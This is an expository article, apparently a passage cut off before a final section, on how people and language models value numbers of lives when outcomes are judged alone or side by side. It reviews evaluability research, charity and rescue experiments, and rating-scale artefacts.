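# Joint and separate evaluation of numbers of lives by language models

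## What joint and separate evaluation are

Joint evaluation and separate evaluation are two ways of asking for a judgment of value. In separate evaluation, a person judges one outcome without seeing any others. In joint evaluation, a person sees two or more outcomes together and rates them in one list or chooses between them. Psychologists have compared the two since the early 1990s because people often value the same things differently, and sometimes rank them in the opposite order, depending on what else they can see.

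Suppose a researcher asks three groups of people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much good a rescue does. The first group reads only about a rescue that saves 10 people, the second reads only about one that saves 1,000, and the third reads about both and rates both. The first group gives the small rescue an average of 80, the second gives the large one 84, and the third gives them 30 and 90. These figures are made up, but experiments with people often show this pattern. Someone who saw only the first two groups' ratings would conclude that people hardly care whether 10 or 1,000 survive, but no one would conclude that from the third group's ratings, which are 60 points apart.

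Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes when the quantity at stake changes, which here is the number of lives. The single-rescue groups show almost none. A valuation curve plots the stated value of a rescue against the number of lives it saves. The same population can apparently have two valuation curves for the same rescues, a nearly flat one in separate evaluation and a rising one in joint evaluation.

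### The curvature exponent

"Nearly flat" is vague, so it helps to have a number. A common way to describe a valuation curve is the formula

value = k × N^p

where N is the number of lives, k is the value of saving one life, and p is the curvature exponent. At p = 1 value is proportional to the number of lives. As p falls towards 0 the curve flattens, and at 0 every rescue has the same value however many people it saves. The table gives the value of a rescue as a multiple of the value of saving one person.

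| Lives saved | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Only the ratio between two numbers of lives matters in this formula. Going from 10 lives to 1,000 multiplies the value by exactly as much as going from 1 to 100. That makes the exponent easy to recover from two judgments: divide the logarithm of the ratio of values by the logarithm of the ratio of lives. In the made-up example the separate ratings stand in the ratio 84 to 80, which gives an exponent of about 0.01. The joint ratings stand in the ratio 90 to 30, which gives about 0.24. (This treats a rating of 90 as three times as much value as a rating of 30, and nothing about a 0-to-100 scale guarantees that.)

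An exponent below 1 is not in itself a mistake, since someone can believe, on reflection, that each further life adds a little less value than the one before. But an explanation is needed for why the exponent changes when the rescues stay the same and only what else is on the page differs.

Some general evidence suggests that separate evaluation bends curves in this way. *Magnitude, Time, and Risk Differ Similarly between Joint and Single Evaluations* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies across a range of contexts. They found that people react more strongly to differences near zero than to differences further up the scale, especially when they judge an option alone. A low exponent gives a curve this shape. At 0.2, the first life saved is worth k and the next 99 are together worth only about 1.5k. However, the studies concern outcome size in general and do not establish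 what the exponent for lives should be.

### The evaluability account

Christopher Hsee, of the University of Chicago's business school, proposed the standard explanation in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). In the paper's first experiment, he asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used book store, with between $10 and $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Both were from 1993. One group of students saw both dictionaries and stated what they would pay for each. Each of the other students saw only one and was told that it was the only music dictionary in the store.

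Students who saw both offered more for B, the bigger one with the torn cover (t = 7.11, p < .001). Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B, though this difference is weak evidence on its own (t = 1.69, p = .1). The experiment was designed to detect the change in the gap between the two modes, and that change was statistically significant (t = 4.56, p < .001). Every student answered in dollars, so the reversal cannot come from a change in the kind of answer. Earlier work on preference reversals had mostly compared choices with prices, where the kind of answer does change.

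Hsee explains this result by the attributes' evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a given value is good or bad when it stands alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad without seeing a second dictionary, but most students have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it by its cover and mostly ignores the number of entries. A student who sees both can compare 10,000 entries with 20,000 and see that one dictionary is twice as complete as the other. The number of entries then affects the student's judgment, and the student values B more highly.

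The hypothesis also predicts the direction of any reversal. The option that is better on the hard attribute should win in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy attribute should win in separate evaluation. However, someone could decide which attribute is "hard" after seeing the result, and Hsee admitted that up to this point the hypothesis had only explained reversals already on record. In his remaining experiments, he tried to do more than explain known reversals.

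In one of them, 112 students set a salary for a computer programmer. Candidate A had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. Candidate B had a 3.0 average and had written 70 programs. This time Hsee also measured evaluability, by asking the students who saw only one candidate to rate from 1 to 4 how much idea they had of how good each figure was. The rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience. As predicted, students set a higher salary for B in joint evaluation, though this result was weak (p = .1), and a much higher salary for A in separate evaluation.

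The best evidence comes from an experiment on CD changers, in which Hsee made a hard-to-evaluate attribute easier to evaluate and the reversal disappeared. Changer A had the better sound, with a "total harmonic distortion" of .003% against .01% for changer B, but it held 5 discs against B's 20. All 202 students were told that lower distortion means better sound. With only that information, A drew higher offers in joint evaluation and B in separate evaluation. Half of the students were also told that most changers on the market range from .002% (best) to .012% (worst), and in that half A drew higher offers in both modes. Once students who saw a single changer knew where its distortion fell in the range, they valued it the way students who saw both did.

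Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) reviewed many studies in which preferences reversed between the two modes, and argued that evaluability explains the reversals. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025), a registered replication of seven older experiments, found a weaker effect in the programmer experiment. It did not find a full reversal, because joint evaluation no longer produced a clear preference. The paper mentions that American universities have moved from a 5-point to a 4-point grade scale, but suggests it is more likely that preferences about such candidates have changed since the 1990s. The joint evaluation result was also the weaker part of Hsee's original finding. There is therefore better evidence that separate evaluation plays down hard-to-evaluate attributes than that joint evaluation will always favour them.

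### From reversals to flat curves

In the dictionary and CD changer examples, each option is better on one attribute and worse on another. The two rescues differ only in the number of lives saved, and nobody expects people who see both to prefer the smaller one. If that number loses weight in separate evaluation, the evaluability account predicts that both rescues will get about the same rating, so the ratings curve flattens but does not turn downward. Hsee distinguished a preference that disappears between groups from one that reverses.

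The ranking of two options can reverse between separate and joint evaluation when the options differ in a second attribute. Hsee (1998) found that when different people judged each set of dinnerware, they rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set that included the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets side by side favoured the larger one. Someone judging a single set can easily evaluate broken pieces, but apparently has more trouble evaluating the number of pieces.

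*The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, a study of charitable giving, shows the flattening with a single attribute. People rated how much need there was for projects that were closer to or farther from their fundraising goals. When people judged the projects side by side, the one farthest from its goal scored 5.92 and the closest scored 4.70, a difference of 1.22 points. When people judged them separately, the scores were 5.84 and 5.59, and the difference of 0.25 was not statistically significant. The farthest project therefore scored about the same in both modes, while the closest scored almost a point lower in joint evaluation. People also found the closest project's need easier to evaluate in joint than in separate evaluation, but reported no difference for the farthest. These ratings concern need for money, not numbers of lives, but the pattern is what we would expect from the evaluability account.

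Hsee and Jiao Zhang later broadened the account in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010) to cover when people are sensitive to the value of an attribute they care about, whether or not their preferences reverse. In their theory, evaluability depends on evaluation mode, knowledge, and the nature of the attribute.

Evaluation mode, the factor discussed so far, determines whether the judge has a second option to compare with. Knowledge means familiarity with the attribute, especially with the range of values it takes and which of them are typical. The extra sentence about distortion ratings in the CD experiment supplied this knowledge, and experience can supply it too. *Frozen by stress* reviews literature in which people were sensitive to how long a familiar stimulus lasted but not to how long an unfamiliar one did. The nature of the attribute refers to whether people have an innate sense of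 which values are good or bad. Anyone can tell that a room is too cold without visiting a warmer room or reading a table of temperatures, but people have no such sense for the distortion of a CD changer.

The factors can substitute for one another. Someone with enough knowledge of an attribute, or an inborn gauge for it, should judge it much the same way in joint and separate evaluation. Someone with neither relies on the comparison that joint evaluation provides. So instead of asking whether people care about numbers of lives, one can ask more specifically what a person who sees only one number can use to judge it.

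### Why a number of lives is hard to judge alone

People know that saving more lives is better, but that does not tell them how good it is to save a particular number. The number of lives can therefore be hard to evaluate on its own, as harmonic distortion is, and flat ratings do not necessarily show indifference. Hsee told his students that lower distortion meant better sound, but they could make little use of ".003%" until they learned the range.

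A rescue of 1,000 people is similarly hard to judge on its own. The number is enormous for a house fire and small for a famine, and the question gives no comparison. Unlike CD changers on the market, rescues have no typical size. Readers may also supply different comparisons for different rescues. Someone who reads about 10 people may think of a bus accident, where 10 is many, while someone who reads about 1,000 may think of an earthquake, where 1,000 is not so many. Both then give high ratings, and both are being sensible.

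It is easy to judge, even in isolation, that saving lives is very good, and both rescues save lives. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), which reviews this literature, notes that the attribute people can judge in isolation is often qualitative, while the one that needs a side-by-side presentation is almost always quantitative. A person who scores each rescue mainly on the qualitative fact that it saves lives, and not on a quantity such as 1,000, will give both about the same score. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014) treats scope insensitivity as a prime example of a wider tendency to weight attributes by how easy they are to evaluate, rather than by something people would consider more relevant on reflection.

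*When Is More Better?* (2005) lists three things that make people insensitive to magnitude: low evaluability, separate evaluation, and relying on feeling when they could calculate. The thought of people being trapped and then saved produces a strong feeling, but not obviously one that should be a hundred times stronger for a hundred times as many people. Joint evaluation seems to weaken the reliance on feeling along with the other two causes, since people take longer over it and reason more about quantities.

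The analogy with CD changers is limited because people do have some grip on numbers of lives. They know what a single life is, whereas most don't know what a unit of distortion is, and they can tell that 1,000 people is a large crowd. They can also do the arithmetic and imagine the smaller rescue before answering, without being prompted. Evaluability therefore gives a reason to expect a flatter curve in separate evaluation, but not a completely flat one. Only experiments with numbers of lives can show how much flatter it is. Evaluability also doesn't establish which curve is the better guide to what people value. Hsee and Zhang (2004) warn in *Distinction Bias* that joint evaluation has errors of its own.

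### Independent prompts

For a language model, separate evaluation means putting each outcome in its own independent prompt, and joint evaluation means putting two or more outcomes in the same prompt. An independent prompt contains no earlier questions or answers. A model's answer depends on its numerical weights, which stay fixed after training, and on the text in the prompt. If the prompt includes an earlier question about 10 lives, that question can affect the answer about 1,000. With independent prompts, nothing carries over from other trials.

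Psychologists call a design between-subjects when each participant sees only one version of the material, as in the single-rescue groups from the beginning. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several versions. If one model rates 500 outcomes in independent prompts, the prompts are in this respect like 500 people who each see one item, because no prompt contains the other outcomes or their ratings. When the model rates the rescue of 1,000 people, it cannot adjust its answer to fit the 80 it gave the rescue of 10. A single conversation with 500 questions is closer to a within-subjects design, because from the second question on the model can compare each outcome with earlier ones.

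Independent prompts to one model differ from separate groups of people because they all go to the same weights. People have different values and use rating scales differently, so researchers need large groups for these differences to average out. If a model's answer varies when a researcher repeats the same prompt, the variation comes from the random element in how the model picks its words. Researchers can also measure a single model's separate-evaluation curve by asking about each quantity in a new prompt that doesn't include the earlier ones. They can't do this cleanly with one person, who will remember the first rescue when rating the next.

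A model can still compare outcomes when the prompt appears to present only one. A rating scale whose top end reads "as good as saving a million people" introduces a second outcome, as does a formatting example that describes a rescue. Stating the range from which the outcomes are drawn would give the model a reference point, as the sentence about typical distortion ratings did for Hsee's students. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also bring up a smaller or larger rescue unprompted.

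The evaluability account leaves open whether models need such help. Their training text contains many reports of disasters with their death tolls, so a model may have more of the knowledge that makes a number meaningful alone than most people do. But models also learn from text written by people, whose judgments of a number seen alone often vary little with its size, so they may judge the same way.

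Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, tested scope sensitivity in six language models using a published survey that asks people what they would pay for better water quality. Economic theory predicts that demand for the improvement falls as its price rises, and that willingness to pay responds to the scope of the improvement and to household income. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score. The survey concerns water quality rather than lives, and passing the scope test shows that a model's valuation responds to quantity but doesn't establish the shape of the curve. A model could pass and still have an exponent of 0.2 when it sees one outcome and 0.8 when it sees two.

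## How people value numbers of lives alone and side by side

The best-known evidence that people neglect quantity is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average. Each respondent saw only one number, so this was separate evaluation. The average offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, which gives a curvature exponent of about 0.02.

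Economists call this kind of survey contingent valuation. It asks people what they would pay for something that no market sells, and courts and government agencies use the answers to price environmental damage. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, a great deal of money depended on whether the method worked. Critics such as Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that people who offer about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 cannot be reporting what the birds are worth to them. The critics thought these people were more likely expressing approval of a good cause, which is the same in every version of the survey.

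Defenders such as Michael Hanemann and Richard Carson replied that the birds survey was poorly done. The researchers had recruited people in shopping malls, and their questionnaire described the deaths as less than 1% of the bird population in the two smaller versions and about 2% in the largest. Anyone who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to offer more for the larger number. The defenders also pointed to more careful surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits.

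In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted that contingent valuation could produce usable estimates. But it regarded a survey as unreliable if the answers did not respond adequately to scope, which left room for disagreement about how large a response was adequate. A survey passes the usual scope test if people offer more for the larger quantity by a statistically significant margin, even if they offer only slightly more for a hundred times as much. So it can be true both that people respond to quantity, as the method's defenders say, and that they respond very little, as its critics say.

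Most of this dispute concerned wildlife, wilderness and clean water. There is less evidence about human lives, though some of it looks similar. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) cites a 1996 paper by Baron and Greene in which people did not offer significantly more money to save ten times as many lives.

### Flat, slowing and falling curves

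Researchers often use the term "scope insensitivity" for three different results. On a flat curve, the value is the same however many lives are saved, and the exponent is 0. On a slowing curve, each further life adds less value than the one before, and the exponent is between 0 and 1. On a falling curve, saving more people has less value than saving fewer, and the exponent is negative.

A person with a slowing curve still prefers the larger rescue whenever both take the same resources. Someone who counts every life equally would make the same choice, and the two would disagree only in harder cases, such as a choice between surely rescuing 100 people and having an even chance of rescuing 1,000. A person with a flat curve would not care which rescue went ahead. A person with a falling curve would rather save the smaller group, even if saving the larger one took no extra resources.

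The three curve shapes also need different evidence. Two quantities are enough to show that a curve falls. Showing that a curve keeps slowing takes at least three, because with only two, a gradual slowdown looks the same as an early jump followed by a level stretch. It is hard to prove that a curve is flat. If two groups of 30 people give answers that do not differ significantly, the curve may be flat, or it may rise too gently to detect with groups that small. Much of the evidence for flat curves comes from comparisons like this.

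### One child against a group

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, of the Hebrew University, tested joint and separate evaluation by asking people to donate real money to save sick children. Their first experiment used separate evaluation only. In it, 153 students could donate any amount of the 20 shekels they had just earned in an unrelated study. Each student read about either one sick child or eight sick children, who would die unless donors raised enough money for a new drug. The sum needed was 1,500,000 shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Some students saw names, ages and a photograph, while the others read only that one child or eight children were in danger.

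When the students could see who the children were, they gave an average of 10.7 shekels to the single child and 5.0 to the group of eight (p = .001). About 10% gave nothing to the single child, compared with 42% for the group. The average gift therefore fell by more than half, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.36. When the children were unidentified, the averages were 6.6 shekels for one child and 8.2 for eight, which do not differ significantly.

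Kogut and Ritov ran two further studies to check whether the single child had seemed to need help more because eight families together can raise a fixed sum more easily than one family can. In one, 166 students rated how likely the money was to be raised, and their ratings hardly differed between versions. In the other, 67 students said what they would hypothetically give when the cost rose with the number of children, from 200,000 shekels for one child to 1,600,000 for eight. They still offered more for the single child, 38.6 shekels against 27.9 (p < .05).

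The second experiment, with 185 students, added joint evaluation and used only identified children. Some students saw one child, some saw a group of seven, and the rest saw both cases side by side. Of those who saw both, half could give to either case or to both, and half could give to only one. Kogut and Ritov removed the single child from the group photograph so that nobody would choose the group just because it included that child. The table gives average gifts in shekels, including students who gave nothing.

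| What the student saw | Gift to the single child | Gift to the group of seven |
|---|---|---|
| One case only | 9.50 | 5.60 |
| Both cases, free to give to either or both | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Both cases, allowed to give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 |

Students again gave significantly more to the single child when they saw only one case, but significantly more to the group when they had to choose between the two. About twice as many chose the group as chose the child, though the paper's counts differ. Its text reports 43 students for the group and 19 for the child, while its table of results implies that about 28 gave to the group and 14 to the child, with the rest giving nothing.

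The middle row matters for the claim that people care about numbers once they can compare. These students saw both cases and gave almost the same amount to each (p = .46). Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 split their gift equally between one child and seven. Seeing both quantities removed the preference for the single child, but people preferred the group only when they had to choose between the two. Kogut and Ritov suggest that people may be reluctant to trade lives off against each other until they have to.

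The students gave less in total when they saw both cases (5.5 shekels when free to split, 7.6 when choosing) than when they saw only the single child (9.5). Kogut and Ritov point out that the amounts are not strictly comparable, because the rules for giving differed. But the single child seems to have lost the advantage largely because people gave that child less, not because they gave the group much more.

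The proposed explanation is that people give according to their feelings. This alone could explain why they give no more to a group than to one child, but they would give less to the group only if the single child aroused more feeling. In a third experiment, again using separate evaluation, 227 students said how much they would give to send one gifted child or a group of eight to a special study programme. When the children were poor and identified, students offered 80 shekels for the single child and 33 for the group, and they also reported more sympathy for the single child (5.6 against 4.3 on a 7-point scale). When students knew nothing about the families' finances, the number of children and the photographs made little difference.

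Differences in sympathy could statistically account for this pattern in the offers. However, the pattern was only marginally significant (p = .059), the offers varied greatly within each group, and the students rated their sympathy after naming a sum. The experiment makes the emotional explanation plausible but does little to rule out others.

### Replications of the falling curve

Kogut and Ritov published two papers on identified victims in 2005, one of which compared separate and joint evaluation. The largest replication is of the other paper. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which students said how much they would hypothetically give to one child or to eight, either identified or not. Each participant in the original and the replication saw only one of these cases. The replication therefore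 tests whether people give less to eight children than to one in separate evaluation, but not whether that preference reverses in joint evaluation.

Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions specified in advance. Participants read about one child or eight children who needed a drug costing $500,000, imagined that they had just earned $5, and said how much of it they would give. The researchers also added versions in which the identified children were American or Russian, and people offered somewhat less for the Russian children. The number of children had no significant effect (p = .067), and any effect was tiny, accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in gifts. Identifying the children did not change this.

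The $5 limit is a weakness. The average gift was around $3, and in one condition about 36% of participants offered the maximum, so some people who would have given more to one version could not. But the limit probably didn't hide an effect like the one in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, because participants could still give nothing. In that experiment, four times as many students gave nothing to the group as gave nothing to the single child.

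Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, found that ratings rose rather than fell when there were more patients to help. In two of his studies, different people rated a medical project that would treat either one identified patient or three. On a scale from 0 to 100, the project scored 87 for three children and 80 for one child, and 70 for three adults and 56 for one adult. Both differences were highly significant, with around 200 people or more in each group. This was not a direct replication, because the studies measured ratings rather than gifts and used three patients rather than eight. Erlandsson nevertheless concludes that the results cast doubt on how robust the preference for a single victim is.

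The fall depended on identifying the victims, and there is also reason to doubt that this makes people help more. Majumder and colleagues review a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects, which found that identifying victims increased help only slightly (a correlation of .05). A later reanalysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found a correlation of .002.

A falling curve is therefore the least well supported of the three. When people have valued a larger number less, something besides the number has usually changed too. Kogut and Ritov's students saw either a portrait of one child or a picture of a crowd of children. In an earlier study that they cite, people offered more to protect the turtles of the Mexican coast than to protect all the reptiles there, but "turtles" calls up a more appealing image than "reptiles". These results give us no reason to expect that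 people will value 1,000 anonymous lives less than 10.

### The same overhead, different numbers of lives

Charity experiments allow a cleaner comparison because they can change the number of lives without changing the picture. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola and colleagues described charities by two figures: how much of each $1,000 went to administration and how many lives the rest would save. Participants recruited online then said how much they would hypothetically donate, up to $500 in total.

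In the first study, with 94 people, one charity spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while the other spent $50 and saved two. People who saw only one charity gave more if it was the one with low overheads ($254 against $156). People who saw both gave $310 to the one that saved more lives and $102 to the other. The preference reversed, as it did with the music dictionaries, with overheads playing the role of the torn cover. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the study and extended it to animal charities. He again found that overheads were easier to evaluate alone and that people who saw both charities followed cost-effectiveness.

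The first study varied both overheads and the number of lives saved, so its results do not show how people's valuation changes with the number of lives alone. The second study, with 201 people in seven groups, allows a clearer comparison because two of its charities had the same overheads of $50 and differed only in whether they saved five lives or two. In separate evaluation, the charity that saved five lives received $284 and the one that saved two received $316, but the difference was not significant (p = .50). In joint evaluation, they received $358 and $60 respectively.

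Donations looked flat when people judged the charities separately, but each group had fewer than 30 people. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is also compatible with people giving about a fifth more to the charity that saves five lives, which would mean an exponent of about 0.2. The study rules out giving in proportion to the number of lives, but it cannot show whether giving stays flat or rises at a slowing rate.

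In the joint evaluation, the way people divided their budget shows which charity they thought better, but it exaggerates how much better they thought it was. The better charity saved two and a half times as many lives and received six times as much money, which would imply an exponent of nearly 2 if gifts measured value. But the budget was limited, so someone who cares only about lives and values each one equally should give all of it to the better charity.

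Participants also took overheads into account in joint evaluation. When the charity that saved five lives spent $900 of every $1,000 on administration, its lead over the charity that saved two shrank to $241 against $161, and the difference was no longer significant (p = .06). When Caviola and colleagues replaced lives with tons of carbon dioxide, people who saw both charities showed no significant preference for the more effective one. Seeing two numbers side by side seems to help most when people already care a lot about what is being counted.

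Another result from Hsee and colleagues' earlier work on outcome size fits the same pattern, this time with animals. According to Erlandsson, people who saw only one figure were willing to donate no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, while people who saw both were willing to donate almost twice as much for the 200. The exponent therefore rises from about 0 to almost 1 when people see both figures.

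### Small rises in separate evaluation

Erlandsson's ten studies, with 9,187 participants, allow a more precise estimate of how flat the curve is when people evaluate a number of lives alone. He set out to test seven influences on helping: whether the patients are identified, what share of those in need a project can treat (as distinct from how many), whether the patients are family or compatriots, whether they need help now or in a year, whether they caused their own illness, whether they are children, and whether they are women. Each participant rated one medical project, rated two side by side, or had to choose between two.

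The design also tests scope, though this was not Erlandsson's main subject. In each study, one group of people rated a project and another group rated the same project with two fewer patients. In nine of the ten studies, both versions treated the same share of those in need. The project with more patients received the higher average rating in eight of those nine. For example, a project for six children scored 69.0 and one for four children 65.4, and projects for six and four women scored 70.2 and 66.8. The average difference across the nine studies was about 4.5 points out of 100.

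If we treat the ratings as amounts of value, the nine exponents run from about −0.04 to 0.20. Most of the differences are too small to be convincing alone, but chance is unlikely to push so many of them in the same direction. People who see one number apparently do respond to it, but weakly. For small numbers of patients, a gently rising curve therefore describes separate evaluation better than a flat one. We can't tell whether the curve keeps slowing as numbers grow, because each study compared only two quantities.

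In joint evaluation, how much the number of patients affected ratings depended on which other feature competed with it. The table shows four comparisons in which one project treats fewer patients but has another feature that might attract help. Ratings are averages out of 100, with the smaller project's rating listed first.

| Smaller project against larger project | Rated separately | Rated jointly | Chose the smaller |
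|---|---|---|---|
| 1 identified child against 3 unidentified | 80 and 80 | 63 and 87 | 13% |
| 4 women against 6 men | 67 and 71 | 66 and 73 | 31% |
| 1 relative against 3 strangers | 70 and 63 | 71 and 76 | 70% |
| 4 patients now against 6 in a year | 69 and 70 | 80 and 71 | 80% |

The first row is the clearest case of the number of lives mattering more when people see both projects. People who saw only one project gave it about the same rating whether it was for a single identified child or three unidentified children. People who saw both rated the project for three children 23 points higher, and 87% chose it. The study of adult patients produced nearly the same result.

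The comparison of women and men comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of patients in joint evaluation, because people who rated six women and six men side by side gave them almost identical scores. Most of the gap between four women and six men can therefore be attributed to the two extra patients. The gap was 3.9 points in separate evaluation and 7.9 in joint evaluation, which correspond to exponents of about 0.14 and 0.28. Joint evaluation roughly doubled the response to number, but the response was still far from proportional, which would require an exponent of 1.

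The last row shows that comparison can also lead people to favour the smaller number. People who saw one project hardly distinguished between treatment now and treatment in a year. When they saw both, they favoured helping four patients immediately over helping six later. A delay, like a number, is hard to judge alone, and joint evaluation made it easier to judge too. In joint evaluation, then, people give weight to whatever they can compare and consider important, which is sometimes something other than the number of survivors.

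In joint evaluation, people rated the project for the three strangers higher than the one for the relative, yet 70% of those who had to choose between them picked the relative. People gave the same ratings to projects for equal numbers of women and men, but 78% chose the women when they had to pick one. Erlandsson suggests that people like to express preferences they can justify, and that a forced choice takes away the most justifiable answer, which is that the two groups matter equally.

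All of these comparisons, including Kogut and Ritov's one child against seven and Caviola and colleagues' two lives against five, involve very small numbers. Erlandsson warns that results might differ with four patients against 600. The birds survey covered a hundredfold range, but only in separate evaluation and only for birds. None of these experiments had participants value rescues of 10 and of 1,000 people both alone and side by side, so the exponents above are a poor guide to how much the two curves would differ at that scale.

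### Unit asking

People who see only one number may lack a reference point, but a researcher could supply one without showing them a second real option. Hsee and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2013, called unit asking. Donors first say how much they would give to help one person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. The first answer is hypothetical, but donors can compare the second with it. Unit asking is a partial form of joint evaluation because each donor considers two quantities, though different donors may see groups of different sizes.

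In the original study, unit asking raised donations for a group of 20 children. Data Colada, a blog that examines published behavioural research, ran two replications and found smaller increases (effect sizes of .24 and .48 standard deviations, against .88 in the original). In the original, people who were asked only about one child and people who were asked only about 20 gave similar amounts, roughly $15 and $18. In both replications, people gave significantly more for 20 children than for one, which suggests that people can respond to the size of a number even when they judge it alone.

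Unit asking could raise donations without making them more sensitive to the number of people helped. If it adds the same amount to every gift, people will give more to a group of 20 and to a group of 200, but the difference between the two gifts will not change. Maier and colleagues tested this in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023). They also tested a longer version, in which donors say how much they would give for one person, then for increasingly large numbers up to the full group. Across four studies with 2,045 people, they found no evidence that donors offered more for the full group when that group was larger. Both versions produced a single boost in donations, and the boost was bigger with the longer version in three of the four studies.

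In three studies, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) asked 3,442 participants to play policymakers allocating help to local aid projects. In the first two studies, people who answered for one unit first were less motivated to help the group than people who answered only for the group.

In a fifth study, with 537 people, Maier and colleagues used contingent valuation instead of asking for donations, and they did find scope sensitivity under every way of asking, including the ordinary one with no preliminary question. This suggests that people in the charity experiments were insensitive to scope partly because they were asked for donations. What donors can spare does not grow with the number of victims, and someone who always gives $20 to a good cause may still think it much better to save 1,000 people than 10. But contingent valuation does not guarantee sensitivity, since it also produced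 the figures of $80, $78 and $88 for the birds.

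## What ratings and choices can each show about a valuation curve

Researchers who compute an exponent from two ratings assume that the ratings are amounts of value, which may be wrong. Someone who rates a rescue at 84 out of 100 has judged how good it is and then converted that judgment into a number, and researchers see only the number. If ratings barely rise with the number of lives, the person may see little difference between the rescues, or may see a large difference but express it within a narrow band of the scale.

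A person's rating of a rescue is R(v(N)), where v(N) is how much the person values saving N lives and R is how the person converts that value into a rating. The valuation curve a researcher wants to know is v. Seeing a second rescue could change v, R or both.

The scale's upper limit alone can flatten ratings. Suppose someone values rescues in strict proportion to the lives saved, sees only the rescue of 10 people, and rates it 80 because it is very good. A proportional rating for 1,000 people would be 8,000, but the scale stops at 100. If everyone would rate the smaller rescue 80, the exponent calculated from their ratings can't exceed about 0.05, however much more they value the larger one. A person who sees both rescues before answering can leave room by rating the small one 1 and the large one 100, which gives an exponent of 1. Ratings would then rise much less steeply in separate evaluation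 than in joint evaluation, even though people's values were the same in both.

Consumer researchers have faced the same problem. Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991), in *Contrast Effects in Consumer Judgments*, asked whether a change of context alters people's mental picture of a product or only how they anchor the rating scale. According to *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?*, if context changes only how people report their views, their ratings should stretch or shrink but stay in the same order. Earlier studies of similarity and attractiveness found that the order changed too, which implies that context sometimes changes how people see the things they rate.

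Joint ratings also depend on which items are rated together. According to *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?*, people spread their ratings further apart in the part of the range where most of the items lie. If a list has many large rescues and few small ones, people will probably rate the large ones further apart, and the curve will look steeper there. The same person could therefore produce a different joint curve from a different list.

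### Birnbaum's 9 and 221

The best-known warning about separate ratings is *How to Show That 9 > 221* (1999), by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. He asked one group of people how large the number 9 was and another group how large 221 was, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was higher for 9, though presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

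Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* and found that this explanation was mostly wrong for 9 and 221. On the original scale, 9 again got the higher rating, but 221 did when people answered with an unnumbered slider or on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The last column of the table gives the curvature exponent that the ratings imply if they are treated as amounts.

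| Response scale | Average for 9 | Average for 221 | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 6.10 | 4.51 | −0.09 |
| Unnumbered slider, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.61 | 3.79 | 0.12 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 | 0.63 |

Many people apparently copied the number they were rating. On the original scale, 54.5% of those who saw 9 answered "9", while those who saw 221 could not copy their number. On the longer scale, more than half of each group copied their number.

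People know how much larger 221 is than 9, and ratings that reflected this accurately would give an exponent of 1. Separate ratings of the numbers gave exponents from −0.09 to 0.63, depending only on the response scale. So an exponent of 0.1 from separate ratings of rescues is weak evidence that people put almost no value on the additional lives.

Copying could also make a valuation curve too steep. If people or language models rate rescues of 10, 50 and 90 people on a scale from 0 to 100, some may repeat the number of lives as their rating. Researchers can avoid this with people by using a slider. A language model has to answer in text, so a researcher could give it verbal categories instead, or ask about numbers of lives well outside the scale.

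Leong and colleagues did find support for Birnbaum's broader point. In two further experiments, people used the slider, so they had no number to copy. They rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). People compare 009 with other three-digit numbers because of its leading zeros, and they compare −2 with other negative numbers. If the same happens with rescues, a rating of 84 could mean "very good for a road accident" for one rescue and "very good for an earthquake" for another. The conversion R would then differ between the two rescues, so even the order of the ratings would be unreliable.

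This problem is smaller when people answer in money, as Hsee's students did, because a dollar means the same thing whatever they are buying. Answers in money have other limits, such as the $5 cap in Majumder and colleagues' replication, which restricts how high an answer can go, as the top of a rating scale does.

### From choices to utilities

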